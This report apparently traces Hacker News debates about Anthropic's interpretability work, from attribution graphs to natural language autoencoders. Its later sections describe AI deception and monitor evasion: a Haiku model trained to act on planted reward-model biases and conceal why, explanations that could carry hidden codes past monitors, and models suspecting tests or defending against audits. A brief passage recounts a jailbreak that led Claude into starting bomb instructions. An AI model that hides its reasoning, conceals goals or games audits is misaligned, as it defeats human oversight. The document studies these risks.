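Chris Olah, who writes on Hacker News as colah3, spent several hours answering questions in the thread. One of his longest exchanges began when the user fpgaminer objected to describing models as trained to output one word at a time. According to fpgaminer, "No user facing LLM today is trained on next token prediction", because developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses and so makes models plan.

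Others corrected this, pointing out that models first learn by predicting the next token and go through reinforcement learning later. The user gwern asked whether the planning would disappear in a model without that later stage, and fpgaminer conceded that it probably exists before reinforcement learning and is strengthened by it. The poem experiment can't settle the question, because it tested only the finished Haiku model.

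Olah separated two meanings of "just predicting the next word". It can refer to training, which for modern models involves more than prediction, or to how the model produces text, which is still one word at a time. But he argued that predicting the next word well requires looking further ahead. When asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer", and choosing "An" over "A" requires information about the word that follows. If the word after the article will be "astronomer" with probability 0.9 and "cosmologist" with probability 0.1, a perfect predictor must give "An" a probability of 0.9, so next-word training itself rewards a little foresight.

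The user bobsomers asked why writing "an" before "astronomer" was more than a statistical pattern, since a model could learn that "an" is common in such contexts without representing "astronomer". Olah answered that memorizing tens of thousands of separate cases is harder than learning to anticipate the word. He had also looked at the attribution graph, where an astronomer feature promoted "An". The graph is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic hadn't published it, so readers had to trust him.

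### Is that planning?

The user lsy accepted the mechanism but objected to calling it planning. In lsy's view, the question already activates "astronomer", which makes "an" more likely, and the model doesn't jump ahead to a later word and then come back. The computation, lsy argued, is almost the same as answering which article goes with "astronomer", while "planning" suggests to most readers a capacity for higher-order reasoning that nobody has found. Another user, cgdl, thought planning should involve some kind of search, ideally with backtracking.

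Olah replied that the couplet was a better example. In that example, the model produces several candidate endings, represents them abstractly, keeps them active at the same time and works backwards from them to the earlier words. He had asked colleagues at several institutions, who mostly found "planning" the most natural term. He was "pretty indifferent" to the name as long as people agreed on the mechanism.

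I think lsy's objection succeeds against the astronomer and is weaker against the rabbit.

A question about someone who studies the stars has almost only one possible answer, and that word comes immediately afterwards. The carrot line leaves the ending of the next line open, and changing the candidate word at the line break changes words several places before the end. Still, neither example shows signs of the search with backtracking that cgdl had in mind.

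The user astrange raised a more basic objection, writing that the model has "nowhere to put a plan and no memory after the token output". This common belief is wrong. Olah explained in another reply that attention passes activations from earlier tokens to later ones, so whatever the model computed at the line break remains available while it writes the rest of the line. The user kazinator was right that a model never takes back a token it has written, but features for the last word of a line can influence the model's choice of the first word.

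Anthropic wrote in the blog post that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", which is a broader claim than the result for about half of the poems in one experiment. The user gwd found a counterexample in the same post. After a puzzle tricked Claude into spelling out "bomb", it began to give instructions and refused only after finishing its first sentence, so it had not planned far enough ahead to refuse at the start.

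### Who changed their mind?

It convinced some readers. The user jacooper wrote that the work "changed my outlook regarding LLMs", and mentioned the arithmetic and language experiments rather than the poem. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum along one path, computes its last digit along another, and combines the results to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the standard method of carrying the 1. In the language experiment, Haiku used largely the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Another user, miraculixx, replied that these were claims, not evidence, but that objection is hard to defend given the researchers' interventions. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, Haiku gave a suitable synonym in each language.

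Other commenters already believed that language models plan ahead. The user modeless was surprised that Anthropic had expected its Haiku model not to plan, because good rhymes seemed impossible without planning. TechDebtDevin said the result "always seemed obvious".

One reader, matthiaspr, proposed a test that anyone could run. He or she defined an invented verb, "habogink", as doing the reverse of a thing's usual function, and asked what it means to habogink a hammer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly that it means pulling out a nail. Another user, Sharlin, objected that this was just a disguised question about the opposite of hammering. The exchange illustrates why Anthropic looked inside its own model, since a model could reach a correct answer in several ways.

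For some readers, no experiment could have settled whether a language model plans ahead. The user geye1234 argued that a computer only passes from one state to the next, whereas a thought is about something, such as a tiger, in a way that a brain state is not. Others replied that a thought might still be identical to a brain state. The debate lasted more than a week, but attribution graphs played no part in it because they describe states, and geye1234 denied that any state could amount to thinking.

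### "Think" and other borrowed words

The user cuttothechase called the post good storytelling but "hand wavy", and objected that it used "thinking" and "mind" throughout. Olah replied that it was a summary for a non-technical audience and linked to the two papers behind it, which total about 150 pages. This addressed the vagueness but not the word choice. AdieuToLogic responded that authors who write that a model "thinks" have to justify the word themselves. The papers are more careful, putting "in its head" in quotation marks, but they also use "planning".

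Several people defended the wording. Workaccount2 argued that nobody has a firm definition of thinking, so the everyday use is fair. According to kazinator, AI researchers have talked about programs having goals and plans since the early days, and avoiding such words would make the ideas harder to follow. The user cbolton used to find biological metaphors for language models misleading, but changed their mind after seeing circuits that inhibit each other, as some circuits in the brain do.

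Two commenters also offered competing analogies. One, rongrobert, wrote that we don't say a car runs, because it moves over the ground by a different mechanism from legs. The other, danielbln, answered that we do say both planes and birds fly. Neither analogy settles what to call the rabbit features, but the car is a good illustration of the worry that a familiar verb can bring in untested assumptions about the mechanism.

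### Peer review and marketing

The user rob74 thought the choice of words looked commercial, because a company that studies its own product will be tempted to make it sound like more than it is, and Anthropic had already given its model a human name. Another user, hansmayer, asked how the "paper" could become a classic without peer review in a scientific journal, and kittikitti saw little point in research on a closed model when "we just have to take Anthropic's word for it". ctoth replied that similar tools might be useful to people working on open models. Someone also linked to a programmer's attempt, as a side project, to replicate earlier interpretability research on Llama 3.2.

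The open-source tools that Anthropic announced in May 2025 were a more substantial answer. With the *circuit-tracer* library, users can compute attribution graphs for models that have suitable transcoders, explore them in a browser and test features by changing them. People from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind replicated and extended the research, and Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, published their work. This work was not fully independent, because Anthropic took part. But it addresses kittikitti's complaint better than a journal could have, because a referee would not normally have been able to look inside Claude either.

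### The argument after March 2025

A small Hacker News thread about the methods paper mostly avoided these disputes and discussed genetic programming, a technique that evolves computer programs through random variation and selection. By April 2025, commenters were citing the research as proof in arguments on other threads, although Lindsey and colleagues had claimed only that particular mechanisms operate in particular contexts. In February 2026, one commenter called the whole field a joke invented to sell chatbots. Hacker News users were still arguing in September 2026 about whether a language model is a "next-token predictor". The term accurately describes how the model produces text but doesn't specify what it computes before each token.

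## Did the research make alignment look more solvable to Hacker News readers?

The research made alignment look more solvable to a few readers. In a 2024 thread that linked to the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, one commenter called the work "a very good starting point for alignment" and could almost see a long path from it to something like the laws of robotics. In the thread "Scaling Monosemanticity" (May 2024), someone who had been upset when OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, wrote that Anthropic was "really killing it right now". Another commenter credited the company with a "race to the top", in which developers compete to look responsible.

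Later research counts against the robotics idea, at least in its simple form. A built-in law would have to recognise a forbidden act and prevent it, but single features turned out to be worse than simpler tools at both detection and steering.

### Is there a problem to solve?

Another commenter in the "Scaling Monosemanticity" thread liked the research but was disappointed that Anthropic tied it to a "basically entirely fictional" AI safety project. Sceptics argued that a model only emits text unless somebody runs it in a loop with tools, so people should mostly avoid doing that. One wanted to start from concrete faults and treat them as ordinary software security problems. An opponent replied that plenty of people would connect any model to the internet just to see what happened, and imagined an AI planner that put a whole economy into rice and tulips 0.001% of the time.

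The advice about loops did not last. By 2026, Anthropic's ordinary traffic included traffic from Claude Code, its coding agent, and one of the company's safety tests checked whether Claude would delete important files while programming.

Commenters also disagreed about whether a model can have goals. One argued that a language model has none and that any goal implied by its output would soon drift. Another replied that DNA contains no explicit goal to survive either, yet selection produces creatures that try hard to survive. In the March 2025 thread on circuit tracing, the user nthingtohide thought a model could hide its goals.

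Other doubts were about money and power. One commenter wrote in 2024 that capital markets have almost no interest in alignment, and another worried more about "alignment for the corporations that wield technology". In the June 2026 thread "Anthropic's Safety Superpower", dofm thought that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted regulatory capture (rules that protect the companies they are meant to restrain), while handoflixue thought Anthropic had behaved most responsibly. Interpretability results can do little to settle that disagreement. A third user, named intended, wrote that Hacker News is "the builder side of the conversation" and that few safety people gather there, which may be why alignment came up so little.

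### What Anthropic hopes for

Amodei made the company's case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence if the model might be deceiving its testers, and compared relying on it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted an "MRI for AI" that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again.

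Amodei described a race between interpretability and AI progress. He would "bet strongly" on such a scan within 5 to 10 years, but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply by someone who once held a similar view, argues that this research is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

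### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented the natural language autoencoder (NLA), Anthropic's next large step towards the scan. The Hacker News thread about it had 239 points and 80 comments after twelve hours.

An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only that explanation and tries to produce the original activation. With $\mathbf{h}$ for the activation and $z$ for the text, training minimises the average of

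$$\|\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\mathbf{h})$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error. The model under study stays frozen throughout.

Nothing in this formula requires the text to be true. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "Russian" and "French" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. If $\pi$ is the swap, then

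$$\mathrm{AR}(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))) = \mathrm{AR}(z)$$

and the error is exactly the same, although every statement about either language is now wrong. In the thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), lern_too_spel made the general version of this argument and concluded that the text could not be trusted "at all". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede the premise.

They rely on the starting point instead. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and both models practised on these summaries. A penalty then discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the practice stage and 60–80% after full training. Without the practice stage, the text in some early runs became garbled while the reconstructions kept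 improving.

### Does the text describe what the model is thinking?

The user rao-v thought this was the first approach to activations that looked like "a plausible path to model understanding", but asked how anyone could tell whether plausible text reflected the model's thinking. NiloCK answered that the verbalizer is never given the words the model is processing, so if its explanation is still on topic, it would be quite a coincidence for the meaning to be unrelated to the activation.

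That is a good argument against explanations being entirely wrong, but it helps less with the details, which are often wrong. For example, one NLA explanation wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than specific ones, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training. All these checks also concern the text the model was reading, and there are no known correct answers for checking claims about its reasoning.

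rao-v's follow-up was sharper. Someone could train a verbalizer to promote obscure 1980s sodas in its explanations, he or she wrote, and lose little accuracy. This seems right, since a reconstructor can learn to ignore a remark that carries no information about the activation. When mike_hearn asked where such a bias would come from in practice, rao-v suggested the models' sense of which stories people like to hear. The practice summaries are an obvious route. The researchers admit that their prompt to Opus "deliberately leads the witness", that it must introduce unknown biases, and that they did not study these carefully.

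Later papers have mostly strengthened the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Slava Chalnev, who invented the same method independently. His explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev took the high score mainly as a sign that the round trip worked, "not that the descriptions are good". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor produces its activation while reading a description inside a fixed prompt, so its state differs from that of a model reading the original text.

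An explanation that mentions dogs when the model is reading a baking recipe is wrong about the recipe, but the model could in principle be representing dogs. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore calls such an explanation "implausible" rather than false. One way around this is to test for hidden facts with known answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages, and asks the model about the writer in 32 phrasings to check whether it can state the answer directly.

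### Could the explanations contain a code?

Within about two hours of the thread's start, the user sobellian raised the possibility that an explanation might read like English but carry its real information in some other way, such as word choice or the order of the points. Another user, phire, proposed having a third model reword every explanation during training, which would destroy any such code.

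The researchers had already run a similar test after training, as chilmers pointed out. They paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This is decent evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. It doesn't rule out the swap of "Russian" and "French", because a faithful paraphrase of a false sentence is still false. dontlikeyoueith illustrated this problem with Opposite Day, the children's game in which people say the reverse of what they mean.

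Two months later, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) showed that such codes can arise without anyone designing them. In an artificial setting where the true answers were known, verbalizers and reconstructors that were trained together consistently settled on false wording that the reconstruction depended on. The share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80, and two natural changes to the training did not fix this. Because the setting was artificial, the result doesn't show that Anthropic's NLAs do the same, but it does make the paraphrase test look much less reassuring.

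A better check is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. azakai suggested this before learning from zozbot234 that the paper included it. The researchers tried it on the carrot couplet again, using Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. At a high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", though the researchers count only about half of the attempts as successes. phire suspected that some "rabbitness" had survived the edit in a hidden form. The researchers suggest more ordinary causes, such as choosing the wrong layer or reconstructing the activation imperfectly.

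The couplet experiment has another weakness, because adding "mouse" might make the model more likely to write that word whatever it was planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus was asked for an odd number, but its instructions implied a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common, even though the edit did not name a number. This is the paper's best evidence that an explanation captured something the model was using. But the setup was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

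### Would a model learn to beat the test?

The user astrange doubted that any way of understanding models could work permanently, because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. A model trained to look good on a new test, astrange wrote, will learn to cheat on it. skybrian replied that "Goodhart's law isn't magic". The model under study is frozen, so it learns nothing from the NLA, and training doesn't reward the two copies for protecting it.

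skybrian was right about the experiment, and astrange had in fact said much the same in another part of the thread: the problem should not arise unless developers use the NLA as a reward in training. But astrange added that using it to make any decision could have the same effect eventually. Anthropic already uses NLAs in audits before release. If it kept retraining a model until the explanations looked harmless, it would be selecting for harmless-looking explanations, even with no NLA in the training loop.

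NiloCK worried that future models might read the research and learn to defend against it. When elil17 asked what that would mean, jdmichal explained that it assumes a model that has its own goals and can plan for them. skybrian thought a motive to cheat could come only from the way training scores a model. Nobody in the thread offered evidence of a model defending against the research.

Goodhart's law may apply more directly to the NLA. The writing in the explanations got steadily worse as training improved the reconstructions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough training the text would probably become a code.

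### Is 12% to 15% a good result?

For a practical test, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that an earlier Anthropic team had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 things that reward models (the systems that score answers during training) supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An AI auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to find the common cause of Haiku's odd behaviour.

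According to Anthropic's post, the auditor, without access to the training data, succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The user comex, who wrote one of the thread's most careful summaries, was not very impressed, finding the result apparently better than existing techniques but "still a rather low percentage". zozbot234 called the method "a very costly hack" that offered some extra debugging ability, while phire thought it a useful approximation for auditing. Anthropic itself described the auditing game as a toy model of misalignment and interpreted the result cautiously.

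How much the low figure matters depends on what an auditor can do with repeated attempts. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 72% to 80% of the time with an NLA, compared with at most 26% without one. The attempts would not be fully independent, because each would examine the same model with the same tools. In a real audit nobody knows the answer in advance, so the auditor would have to tell a correct report from eight or nine wrong ones.

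The test was also easier in one respect than comex's summary suggests. The researchers applied the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Destructotor noticed in the appendix that NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor facing an unknown problem would not know which layer to choose. When auditors could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the documents about the invented study, ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA did raise their success rate when they could also search the data from the later stages.

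This falls far short of Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027, though finding the cause of a behaviour is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

The paper's most convincing practical success is the diagnosis of a more ordinary fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, and in one case replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left untranslated, and they found such examples. This is close to what the sceptic of 2024 had asked for, a concrete fault with a cause that engineers could check.

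The safety findings are harder to verify. Anthropic's post reports that NLA explanations suggested Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure rose when researchers steered the model towards suspecting a test, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when tests were rewritten to be more realistic. But in a blackmail test, it showed less suspicion than Claude had openly written down, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Users who tried the public demo on open models also had mixed results. NitpickLawyer couldn't make sense of the output for Llama, and hijohnnylin, from the website hosting the demo, replied that it was probably using the weaker of two versions.

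### From "is anything there?" to "can we trust it?"

The threads partly support the idea that the objections changed in this way. In 2024, commenters argued at length about whether language models understand anything, and critics of the paper asked whether its features were real or new. In 2026, commenters in the longest technical exchanges took it for granted that activations contain meaningful information and asked whether the NLA reported it correctly.

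Some commenters were still raising the older question in the May 2026 thread. The user dtj1123 asked what it means for "a pile of matrix algebra" to believe something, and mlmonkey did not see how a model could plan in its activations. The commenter who compared interpreting features to reading tea leaves had already asked the newer question in 2024.

The tools probably explain some of the change. People have to label a feature, so readers ask whether the label fits. An NLA produces sentences such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", so readers ask whether they are true. The threads also drew different people, so they aren't evidence that anyone changed their mind.

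Interest in the research continued after May. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), published in July, scored higher than the NLA post. It bears on the trust question because, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread's summary, the accompanying paper found that Claude can report on only a small set of its representations, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already suggested that some information in a model might not be expressible in words, and were unsure whether an NLA would detect a danger stored that way.
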